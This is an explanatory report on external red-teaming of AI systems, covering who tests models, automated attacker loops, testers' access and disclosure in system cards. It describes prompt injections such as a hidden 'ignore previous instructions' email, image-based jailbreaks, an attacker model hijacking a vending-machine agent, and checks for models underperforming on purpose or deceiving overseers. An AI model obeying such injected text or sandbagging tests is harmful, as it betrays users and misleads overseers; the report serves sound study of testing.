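# External red-teaming of deployed AI systems: access, capacity and accountability

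## What red-teaming an AI system means and who does it

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it to find out how it fails. A tester may try to talk a chatbot into giving instructions for a weapon, or plant a command in a web page to see whether an AI assistant that reads the page will carry it out. AI companies employ people to do this and also invite outsiders. Other people attack the released products uninvited. Outsiders usually see less than employees do, but have less reason to hope the system does well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes internal pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a product can launch on schedule.

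Red-teaming has no settled definition. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes a US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, which defined it as organised testing that looks for "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system, usually under controlled conditions and together with the developers. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, restricts the term to evaluation by third parties, which would exclude companies' in-house teams. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed industry cases and research and found that red-teaming exercises differed in what people tested, the setting, and what they did with the results. The purpose was often vague. A company's announcement that it has "red-teamed" a product therefore gives the public little information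 unless it also explains who tested what, and for what purpose.

### From war games to GPT-4

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, when independent evaluators acted as attackers and looked for weaknesses in classified systems. By the 1990s, other organisations were hiring "tiger teams" of experts to test their own defences in much the same way.

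Microsoft founded its AI Red Team in 2018, and at first the team looked mainly for conventional security holes and for inputs that fooled older machine-learning models (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, 2025). OpenAI brought in outside testers for its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and in August of that year it began recruiting experts to attack GPT-4, the language model it released the following March. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* puts their number at more than 50, while *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, gives 41. Their fields included chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education. The Financial Times (2023) reported that each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and that most of those it interviewed earned about $100 an hour. OpenAI conceded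 that it had drawn mostly on highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably influenced what they looked for.

Governments took an interest in red-teaming in 2023. That July, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to have both their own staff and outsiders red-team their models. The UK government included red-teaming and other measures from those commitments in a list of nine safety processes for AI developers. In August, members of the public attacked language models at the hacker conference DEF CON, in what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever. According to *Reality Check* (2025), such public exercises complement expert testing and widen the range of risks covered. The 2023 commitments now have a successor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes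 a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

### How red-teaming differs from other kinds of testing

Suppose a company sells an assistant that can browse the web, read a user's inbox and send email. To benchmark it, a tester would give it a fixed list of requests, some for phishing messages and some innocent, and count how often it responded properly. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) sums up this kind of test in one question: "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" Because the list doesn't change, the tester can compare this year's assistant with last year's, or with a competitor's.

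A red-teamer starts from a goal, such as making the assistant forward the user's private mail to a stranger, then tries rephrasing the request, changing language, spreading it over several conversations or setting a trap on a website until something works. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) compares evaluation to running existing software tests, and red-teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that benchmarks measure harms somebody has already thought of, so they are of little use when a model acquires an unfamiliar ability. To find out whether a persuasive language model could run a scam, for instance, Microsoft's team jailbroke one, connected it to speech software and built an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation.

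Red-teaming usually produces examples of failures without a reliable estimate of how often ordinary users would encounter them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* accordingly treats red-teaming as a way to find and rank risks that others can then measure systematically. Successful attacks often become test items in later benchmarks.

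Expert probing is closer to red-teaming, and people often confuse the two. In expert probing, a fraud investigator might try to carry out a realistic scam from start to finish with the assistant and judge how much it helped. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) separates expert probing from red-teaming, a term the company now reserves for stress-testing particular safeguards. In 2022, the experts who tested GPT-4 did both, and OpenAI acknowledged at the time that it was using "red teaming" informally and wanted clearer terms.

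Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to assure others that the claims are true or that the organisation meets a standard. If a company claims that its staff review suspicious messages before its assistant sends them, an auditor would ask for the records and interview the staff. The auditor may well use red-teaming as evidence, but a failed attack cannot show that staff review the messages.

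Incident investigators start work after something has gone wrong. If an assistant has sent a customer's tax return to the wrong person, for example, they must reconstruct which message it read, what it did next and why no safeguard stopped it. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) treats incident reporting and incident response as separate tools, and warns that mechanisms that conflate them may be too broad to act on or too narrow for oversight.

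### The model and the product around it

Ahmad and colleagues define a model as an algorithm trained on data that makes predictions or decisions. They define a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as software, hardware and an interface. In the email assistant, the model writes the text. The company adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not normally see), filters on inputs and outputs, permission to open and send mail, and monitoring for abuse. The deployed system is the model and these additions together, as customers use them.

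Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and they surround it with filters, account checks and monitoring. An input that gets past these defences is a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests. Some jailbreaks are crude. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepts pictures, it usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but it often complied when they laid the same sort of instruction over an image.

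In a jailbreak the attacker is normally the user, while prompt injection lets a third party attack through material that the system reads. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an attack on an assistant that summarises email, in which a scammer sends the victim a message with a hidden instruction to ignore previous instructions and output a malicious link. This can work because language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the data they are given. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts at this kind of attack on 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each model.

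Someone who tests a model on its own in a chat window cannot find weaknesses that depend on malicious content in an inbox, or attacks that run through several components. In one Microsoft operation, the red team used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions, used a prompt injection to make the system write a script that called them, and then ran the script to extract private user data.

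A product can be unsafe even if it is built on a safe checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model from some stage of its development. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company can change the risk without changing the checkpoint, by enabling a new tool, relaxing a filter or sending some users' requests to a different model. They add that safe components can form an unsafe system. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in an isolated chat may still contribute to harm once a developer lets it chain many actions together. Microsoft learned to test both the model and the application when it built Bing Chat on GPT-4. More than 20 of its experts probed the raw model, and more than 50 later attacked the application in weekly rounds, finding new risks beyond those already on their list.

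The product can also be safer than the model. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through its programming interface without such a prompt. The gap was wider for Mythos 5, which scored far higher than the older Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing code to exploit security flaws. Filters in the related product Fable 5 detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as the older model on such tasks. Two customers may also be using different systems. OpenAI applies stricter refusals on its Astra model to accounts it considers higher risk, and a tester with an ordinary account will not see them.

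Testers sometimes want to examine a model without its safeguards, because if it refuses to help with a dangerous experiment, they can't tell whether it could have helped. Developers therefore make helpful-only models, which answer even harmful requests. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Opus 5 to test whether it could run an online influence campaign by itself, and found it well below the capability needed. The ordinary version continued to refuse. Readers of test results need to know whether a finding is about a model's ability or its safeguards.

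Testers may also ask for the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which companies often hide from users. OpenAI has shown it to several outside organisations so they could look for signs that a model was deliberately underperforming on a test, which the final answer alone might not reveal.

Most of what the public learns about red-teaming comes from system cards, the documents that companies publish with their models to describe tests and safeguards. A card from Anthropic in June 2026 has sections on child safety, mental health, political bias, the misuse of AI agents, and outside red-teaming for prompt injection. Companies write these cards themselves, and Brundage and colleagues found that the cards often omit details of outside testers' methods and sometimes do not name the testers.

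### Four kinds of tester

| Tester | Who chooses the questions | Who pays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal staff | The company | The company | The company |
| Commissioned outsiders | The company sets the scope; testers may widen it | Usually the company | The tester, often only after company approval |
| Government institutes | The institute, within the access it has | Taxpayers | The institute, subject to any agreement with the company |
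| Independent testers | The tester | The tester, or an employer, funder or prize-giver | The tester, at some legal risk |

Internal red teams can start earliest and see the most, but they may not decide how to handle the risks they find. Microsoft's team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. Internal testers can also use software to write attacks. Google DeepMind used one language model to write about 500,000 test questions for another, its Gopher chatbot, and some of the questions drew offensive replies.

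Commissioned testers may be individual specialists, university groups or organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models and now has a team with employee-like access at Anthropic. At OpenAI, according to Ahmad and colleagues, internal staff generally make the initial choice of what to test, and outside testers refine or broaden it. OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and need the company's approval to publish. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and says payment does not depend on the result. But the company being tested still chooses the testers and can choose others next time.

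Government institutes do not need the developer's money, but they usually need its cooperation to test a model before release. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have both done such testing, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. CAISI also publishes comparisons that are presumably unwelcome to some developers, such as its report that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack through prompt injection than leading American ones.

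Independent testers need only an account. SecurityWeek reported that, soon after Anthropic released Fable 5, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got around its safeguards, and posted screenshots and what was supposedly its system prompt. The post didn't need Anthropic's approval. Such testers see only what the product displays, however, and readers may have little more than the screenshots to go on. Bug bounties fall between independent and commissioned work because the company writes the rules and pays for valid findings, while outsiders decide how to attack. Anthropic's June 2026 card lists a live bounty for prompt injection.

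## How companies run internal and commissioned red teams

Microsoft has published an unusually detailed account of how its internal red team works. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw on more than 80 operations that the company's AI Red Team carried out between 2021 and October 2024. The operations covered more than 100 products, including bare models and finished applications such as copilots and plugins. The paper offers eight lessons and five case studies, and is good evidence of how an experienced team works. It is much weaker evidence of how safe the products are, because it gives no failure rates and Microsoft was examining its own products.

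### From a list of harms to a launch decision

Microsoft's testers start from the damage a product could do and work backwards to the attacks that might cause it. They consider what the system can do and where people will use it. A model that helps people write stories is less worrying than the same model summarising patients' medical records. Ability matters because some attacks work only on capable models. A large model may decode a disguised instruction that a small model can't, so testing the small one for that weakness would waste time. While testing Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the team also noticed that the larger ones generally followed instructions better, which may make them easier to jailbreak.

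Each harm then becomes a test goal. Bullwinkel and colleagues break an attack down into the system, the person the testers imitate, the techniques, the weakness those techniques exploit, and the resulting harm. The person need not be hostile. In recent operations, the testers played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who talked of self-harm, to see how a chatbot would respond. The team thinks harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user encounters it by accident than when an attacker elicits it deliberately, although most AI safety research assumes an attacker.

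Simple manual tricks often work as well as attacks calculated from the model's internals, which take a lot of computing power and usually need access that commercial products don't give. Testers also examine the ordinary software around the model. One video-processing product contained an outdated component that a malicious file could exploit to reach internal resources. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

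Automation lets red teams search more widely for failures. Microsoft's free toolkit, PyRIT, rewrites prompts, runs known attack strategies and scores the replies. It can also easily send the same prompt many times. This is useful because a model can answer the same request differently each time, so asking once reveals little about how often it fails. To check an image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's team used prompts that didn't specify anyone's gender, sent each one 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

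Somebody must then decide which replies count as failures. PyRIT can use a language model as the judge, and Bullwinkel and colleagues find that this works for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech. They trust it less in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where they have called in specialists. Testers can usually reproduce and explain a conventional security flaw, but a harmful reply may not recur, the testers may not know what triggered it, and people may disagree about whether it was harmful.

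The product teams may then retrain the model, change a filter, or fix ordinary software, as in the video product. Any of these changes can introduce a new weakness, so Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of attack and repair.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company checks new models against jailbreaks that worked in earlier rounds. Old attacks mainly show whether known vulnerabilities are still fixed, and a model may have seen similar attacks in training, so OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker model that it had kept out of Astra's training. In a harder test, attackers adapted to Astra's answers over several turns, and Astra passed only if it avoided giving unsafe help in every attempt. This standard is demanding because an attacker with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt would get through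 about 63% of the time if given 100 attempts. OpenAI ran these jailbreak tests without its production filters, so they measure one layer of the product's defences.

OpenAI required an alignment evaluation and a period of restricted use before its own staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent. The evaluation checks whether the model stays within what people have authorised.

Test results are often only loosely tied to launch decisions. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an expert panel convened by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine developers, reports that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group. It also found no clear indication of which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of the executives. At xAI, no procedure connected a breached risk threshold to a deployment decision.

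### How software generates attacks

Automated red-teaming repeats a short cycle many thousands of times. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes the main parts, and the general procedure runs as follows:

1. A person or a language model writes a goal, such as getting the target to give a certain kind of illegal advice, and a rule for recognising success.
2. An attacker model writes a prompt meant to achieve the goal.
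3. The target replies, or acts if it has tools.
4. A judge scores the result. The judge may be a classifier, a set of rules or another language model. The program also scores how far the attack differs from earlier ones.
5. The attacker uses the scores to choose its next attempt. If developers are training the attacker, they adjust it so that high-scoring kinds of attack become more likely.
6. The program returns to step 2 until it runs out of attempts, and saves the attacks that worked. Developers train the target on them or add them to a test set, then start again on the changed target.

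Roughly, the attacker looks for a prompt *x* that maximizes *J*(*g*, *T*(*x*)) + *λD*(*x*), where *T*(*x*) is the target's reply, *J* is the judge's score for the reply against the goal *g*, *D* measures how much *x* differs from earlier attacks, and *λ* is the weight developers give to variety. The attacker can keep repeating one trick if *λ* is too low, or produce strange prompts that don't work if it is too high. OpenAI reported both faults in earlier automated systems and introduced its reward for variety to correct them.

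OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a much larger version of the cycle, in which the company trained an attacker, GPT-Red, and a group of defending models at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a genuine failure, such as a successful prompt injection. The defenders earned a reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so they could not win by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training the GPT-5.6 models.

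In a copy of an earlier prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%. It also attacked a working AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. This test covered a live system with its tools, and GPT-Red had incomplete information about how the system worked.

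But people had chosen the goals in both cases. The contest measured skill at reaching a set target, and a program that searches for one kind of failure may miss another. For instance, human testers of GPT-4o found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. A program searching for prompt injections would not have been rewarded for finding this.

The judge is another weak point. If it scores a confident but useless answer as dangerous, the attacker will learn to elicit more of them, and the developer will spend time fixing harmless behaviour. If it misses a dangerous answer, the program discards a real failure. These errors are a particular problem in the specialised fields where Microsoft found language models unreliable as judges. SiliconANGLE (2026) also reported that GPT-Red was weak at attacks spread over several exchanges and had limited reach with image-based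 prompt injection.

Developers also risk training a model to resist mainly their own attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that preceded Astra, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but OpenAI had used GPT-Red to train it. Astra's results allow a rough comparison with an outside test. On OpenAI's automated tests of malicious instructions hidden in outside material, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. Gray Swan, a company that builds red-teaming tools, supplied 1,810 attacks selected from its public attack competitions. Against a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, averaged across scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

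The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because more attempts give an attacker more chances to succeed. But at the failure rate in OpenAI's own test, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed in at most about 3% of scenarios, so the number of attempts explains only part of the gap. Gray Swan's attacks were presumably also harder, or less like those in Astra's training. Astra had improved on both tests, but the internal score alone would have made it look less vulnerable than Gray Swan's test showed.

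Companies can keep running automated attacks on their own systems after release. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used a trained automated attacker to look for exploits in its browser agent, which customers were already using, so that it could patch them before criminals found them.

### What system cards disclose about internal testing

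Companies tend to disclose more about their techniques than about the people who used them. The Future of Life Institute compared what developers had published about drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. Much of the work they described is capability testing rather than red-teaming in the narrow sense, but the comparison gives some idea of how hard internal testers pushed the models.

For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported ten trials per challenge on a cybersecurity benchmark and used helpful-only models in its tests on weapons and AI research. Meta gave Muse Spark up to 30 attempts at each challenge on the same benchmark and a full set of hacking tools. OpenAI allowed GPT-5.5 several attempts and let it work on computers with similar tools. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in a mode that lets the model reason for longer, but referred readers to its report on an earlier model for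 more detail on its method. xAI reported using versions of Grok 4.1 without safeguards. The Institute found no such description from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

A model that fails a hacking challenge once may solve it on the tenth attempt, or when it can use the right software, so the public can learn little from a low score if the company doesn't say how many attempts it allowed. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial, a controlled comparison of what people can do with and without a model's help, on its flagship model in the index. Anthropic had run such trials for the previous version, Opus 4.6, but not for Opus 4.7.

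### Commissioning outsiders

A company that invites outsiders makes many of the same choices, but it must also decide whom to invite and what to show them. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI matches testers to the risks it expects. For GPT-4, it prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and the risk that the model could act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it placed more weight on experience with misleading pictures, bias and representation. It also considers testers' languages, ages, education and location.

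The version of a model that testers receive determines which questions they can answer. Testing an early model without safeguards can reveal dangerous abilities while there is still time to plan for them. But that model may be awkward to use and less capable than the finished one, and its failures may no longer matter by release. A later version with refusals and filters lets testers look for gaps in them. Only the released product has all the safeguards customers will encounter, including enforcement against abusive accounts, but by then the public is already exposed to any flaws the testers find.

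OpenAI then writes instructions for the testers. For an exploratory exercise, it may describe the model and let experts follow their own ideas. For a structured one, it may specify the kind of attacker, the areas to test and the form of the report. Testers can work through a programming interface, which allows them to send many prompts automatically, through the ordinary product, which is closer to what a customer would experience, or on a special feedback platform, where they can compare several replies side by side.

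Testers usually record the prompt and reply, the type of harm, its severity and their reasons for that rating. OpenAI staff then check each example against company policy. Some examples break an existing rule, and others show behaviour that no rule covers. If the testers and the company disagree about what is acceptable, the company decides at this stage.

Companies can turn useful findings into repeatable tests. Testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps involving misinformation, sexual content and images of self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on theirs, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote each one. A few weeks of human effort can therefore help test later models with little extra work. But the new tests have the same blind spots as the testers, and later versions of a product may fail in ways nobody thought to look for.

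OpenAI's larger exercise for GPT-5 had three parts: research before deployment, tests of the safeguards on its API, and tests inside ChatGPT. In one test, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement tried to use the model to plan violent attacks. They saw replies from GPT-5's reasoning version and the older o3 side by side, without knowing which was which, and judged GPT-5's reply safer 65.1% of the time. OpenAI attributed the difference to how much detail the models gave and to new safety training. The result supports the claim that GPT-5 was safer than o3 in these conversations, but it doesn't establish that either model was safe enough.

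Two outside groups spent two weeks looking for prompt injections in ChatGPT's connections to other services. They reported 47 findings, of which 10 were notable. OpenAI changed some safeguards before release but launched the product with work on other risks still planned.

OpenAI's system card now lists a total of more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts. Around the time of the launch, CyberScoop quoted a figure of more than 9,000 hours from the card. System cards change after publication, so even basic facts about a test can depend on when somebody read the document.

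Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that reading violent or hateful material can harm testers, particularly members of the groups it targets. They also note that early access may give some researchers or businesses an advantage over competitors who were not invited. They add that companies need people with more expertise to recognise a dangerous answer as models become more expert.

### Three kinds of outside assessment

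Alongside red-teaming, which it confines to stress-testing safeguards, OpenAI commissions three forms of third-party assessment:

- In an independent evaluation, an outside organisation applies its own methods to a question such as whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. For GPT-5, outside groups examined the model's ability to work alone over long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems.
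- In a methodology review, outsiders examine the company's experiments and its interpretation of them. They may recommend changes without running the model themselves.
- In expert probing for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biologists tried their own scenarios on helpful-only versions and scored how much the models could help an expert like themselves and how much they could help a novice.

The categories are useful because they stop a company from presenting every conversation with an expert as an attack on its safeguards, but they overlap. The security professionals who tested GPT-5 judged how useful its advice was, as in expert probing, and also looked for jailbreaks. Customer feedback is different from these kinds of testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions nearly 200 early-access partners who reported on real uses of the model, but lists their feedback separately from red-teaming.

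### What reviewers changed in the gpt-oss experiments

OpenAI commissioned a methodology review before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model is open-weight, which means people can download the numbers that determine its behaviour, run it on their own computers and train it further. A criminal could remove its refusals and train it on dangerous material, and OpenAI could not withdraw it afterwards. The company tried to estimate the worst case by doing this retraining itself, in biology and cybersecurity, to see whether the result would reach what its safety policy calls "High" capability.

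OpenAI argued that few outside organisations had the equipment and expertise to repeat such experiments, so it asked several to review them. METR received an early draft of the research paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a trial on an older model, o4-mini. METR and other reviewers then questioned the researchers. OpenAI limited the review to recommendations about catastrophic risk that it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not assess all of the model's abilities or judge whether OpenAI should release it.

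METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model must find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3, which was close to the High threshold, had already beaten the experts' scores on the other three of four biology tests, so an error in ProtocolQA could affect how the company classified a model. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overstated models' performance, corrected it and retested all the models. It also retrained gpt-oss on laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes, so that the test would measure its ability more fairly.

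OpenAI made other urgent changes. It stated its assumptions about an attacker's money and skill, and published results from a version of the model trained only to stop refusing. Without that comparison, readers could not tell whether the original model failed because it lacked the knowledge or because it refused.

| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to draw out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
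| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Further information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's recommendations. METR's count may differ because it considered its urgent request for clear criteria for High capability only partly addressed. OpenAI first said it made a broad judgement based on test results, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not disclose them. METR could therefore help improve the measurements without knowing what result OpenAI would consider too high.

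The review clearly changed the experiments before release. Most of the changes OpenAI accepted improved work it was already doing, and OpenAI left out four of the six additional tests. The account comes from METR, which makes a flattering summary less likely, although METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish it.

### How developers compare

The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on outside testing before release from system cards, other public documents and a survey of the companies, up to June 3, 2026. Its findings for nine models were as follows:

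| Developer and model | Outside testers named | Deepest access described | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Unreleased checkpoint with full chain of thought | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | Helpful-only model; chain of thought where needed | Offered to all; some decline |
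| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Model with safety filters disabled | Yes |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Deloitte, Faculty AI and Frontier Design | Helpful-only model | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None | Not stated | Not stated |
| Z.ai, GLM 5 | None; the company said it had commissioned no such tests | None | None |
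| DeepSeek V4, Alibaba Cloud Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | None | Not stated | Not stated |

The table partly reflects how much companies disclose. Outsiders may have tested DeepSeek's model even though its entry is blank, and a long list doesn't prove that the testing was thorough. Besides testing, some of the organisations Meta named helped design experiments and interpret results. OpenAI's outside testers finished after its staff had begun using GPT-5.5 widely, whereas Meta said its outside tests came before broad internal use.

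Some developers had become more open since the Future of Life Institute made a similar comparison in November 2025. It had found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, and Google had not named the organisations that tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Others had become less open. Z.ai had earlier reported tests by a Chinese government research academy, and xAI had said that outsiders tested Grok 4, without naming them. Anthropic had named Apollo Research and the UK institute for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only the UK institute for Opus 4.7. The more recent comparison was made before METR received employee-like access to Anthropic.

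Outside work can also continue between launches. OpenAI reported that in May 2025 the UK institute began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, as part of an ongoing collaboration. A list of testers for one model may not show this kind of arrangement.

The panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+, xAI a D- and the other four an F. Panel members especially criticized the lack of independent review. The Institute did not find that outsiders had checked the accuracy and quality of the company's own dangerous-capability tests for any of the nine flagship models. OpenAI had said after the gpt-oss review that it hoped to use the approach elsewhere, but the index records no comparable review for GPT-5.5.

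### Is Microsoft an outsider?

OpenAI's account of outside assessments of GPT-5 includes one by Microsoft's AI Red Team. More than 70 Microsoft security and safety experts tested several checkpoints over several weeks. They attacked the model by hand and used PyRIT to run almost a million hostile conversations, covering 18 areas of harm from malware to emotional dependence. They judged its safety profile to be among the strongest of OpenAI's models, but found that tailored attacks over several turns sometimes worked and that the model needed to respond better to some users in mental distress. OpenAI's summary gives no failure rate for the million conversations, so readers can't tell how often those attacks succeeded.

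The testers did not work for OpenAI, and they brought their own tools and experience. Microsoft also had a practical reason to look for faults, because it builds products on OpenAI's models, as it did with Bing Chat, and any problems it missed would hurt its own customers.

Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and benefits when OpenAI's models sell. CyberScoop reported that a Microsoft blog post in the week of GPT-5's launch quoted Sarah Bird, the company's product chief for responsible AI, praising the model's safety profile. In a survey of developers, the Future of Life Institute described independent testers as organisations with "no financial/governance ties" to the developer. Microsoft does not meet that description, but the Institute listed Microsoft's team among GPT-5's external testers in November 2025.

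A strict reading of independence would exclude other testers too. For GPT-5.5, the Future of Life Institute lists only METR and the American and British government institutes as having no financial ties to OpenAI. Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio have no governance ties to OpenAI, but are not on that list. Being paid for a test, on terms that OpenAI says don't depend on the result, still differs from owning part of the company, because the value of an investor's stake may well depend on whether the product succeeds. Microsoft's 70 experts are best described as a business partner's internal red team. They could find flaws that OpenAI's staff had missed, but their favourable verdict should not count as independent confirmation that GPT-5 was safe.

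## What access outside testers get and what it lets them find

The version of the model is only one part of the access that a company gives outside testers. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. They focus on testing for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a biological weapon, but the same limits on access affect people who attack safeguards. They ran no experiments, but sorted the arrangements that companies have described publicly and more ambitious ones from research on open-weight models. They may therefore have missed access that companies gave privately.

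### From the public product to the model's internals

Someone testing a released product can find out whether customers can get harmful help from it today, but the product's refusals may hide what the model could do without safeguards. Request limits may also leave the tester with too few answers for a reliable estimate.

With black-box access before release, testers send prompts and read the outputs. Charnock and colleagues also count access to checkpoints, helpful-only models, versions with the filters switched off, and the raw chain of thought as black-box. Testers can compare versions with and without filters to measure how much the filters contribute. By this definition, the deepest access that the Future of Life Institute found in its comparison of nine flagship models was still black-box.

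Black-box testers still have to guess which prompts to try, and they can't cover everything users might type, so they can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in 1,000 tries, a tester who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. The tester would need roughly 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Grey-box access reveals some of the signals behind a reply. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing among them. If the company shows testers these probabilities, they can calculate how likely a particular reply *y* to a prompt *x* is, without waiting for it to turn up:

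log *P*(*y* | *x*) = log *P*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *P*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + …

Here *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the first and second tokens of the reply, and the sum continues to the last token. This method works best for multiple-choice questions, because a dangerous answer in free text can take countless forms. The estimates vary less than those from repeated sampling, so testers are less likely to misjudge the model's ability because of a lucky or unlucky run.

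Grey-box testers may also fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). If this brings out an ability the model had seemed to lack, its safety training may have suppressed the ability without removing it. Testers can also see how the filters responded to a request and work out whether a filter or the model blocked it.

White-box access lets testers read and change the model's internals. These include activations, which are the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer, and gradients, which measure how small changes inside the model would alter its output. Testers can use gradients to search for changes that produce a harmful reply. They can also train a probe, a simple classifier that looks for patterns in the activations, such as signs that the model is lying. Charnock and colleagues expect these methods to reduce missed dangers the most. For instance, a model may have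 a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, and a tester who can only send prompts would have to find its trigger by chance.

### Information and time

Two people can test the same model and reach different conclusions if one of them knows more about it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information:

- Details of the training data suggest which dangerous subjects the model may have learned.
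- The system prompt and the list of tools help testers tell whether a model failed to answer because it didn't know or because its instructions forbade it.
- The company's own test results let outsiders compare them with theirs and look for conflicts.
- Details of the safeguards, such as how often a filter misses harmful text, help testers decide where to attack.

Companies can share any of these sparingly or in full. For internal results, the least they might offer is a yes-or-no assurance, such as the statement OpenAI once gave METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. An assurance like this gives a tester some context, but nobody can check it without seeing the results. With full reports and transcripts, a tester could judge whether a low score reflected a weak model or a weak test, and find out whether the company had published only the results it got with safeguards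 switched on.

With more time, testers miss fewer dangers and raise fewer false alarms. In one to three weeks, they can apply existing methods and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't build tools for the new model or rerun tests that broke. Reruns also help them discard alarming results that don't hold up. The EU's code of practice for AI developers treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. But during a long test, the company may change the model considerably before releasing it.

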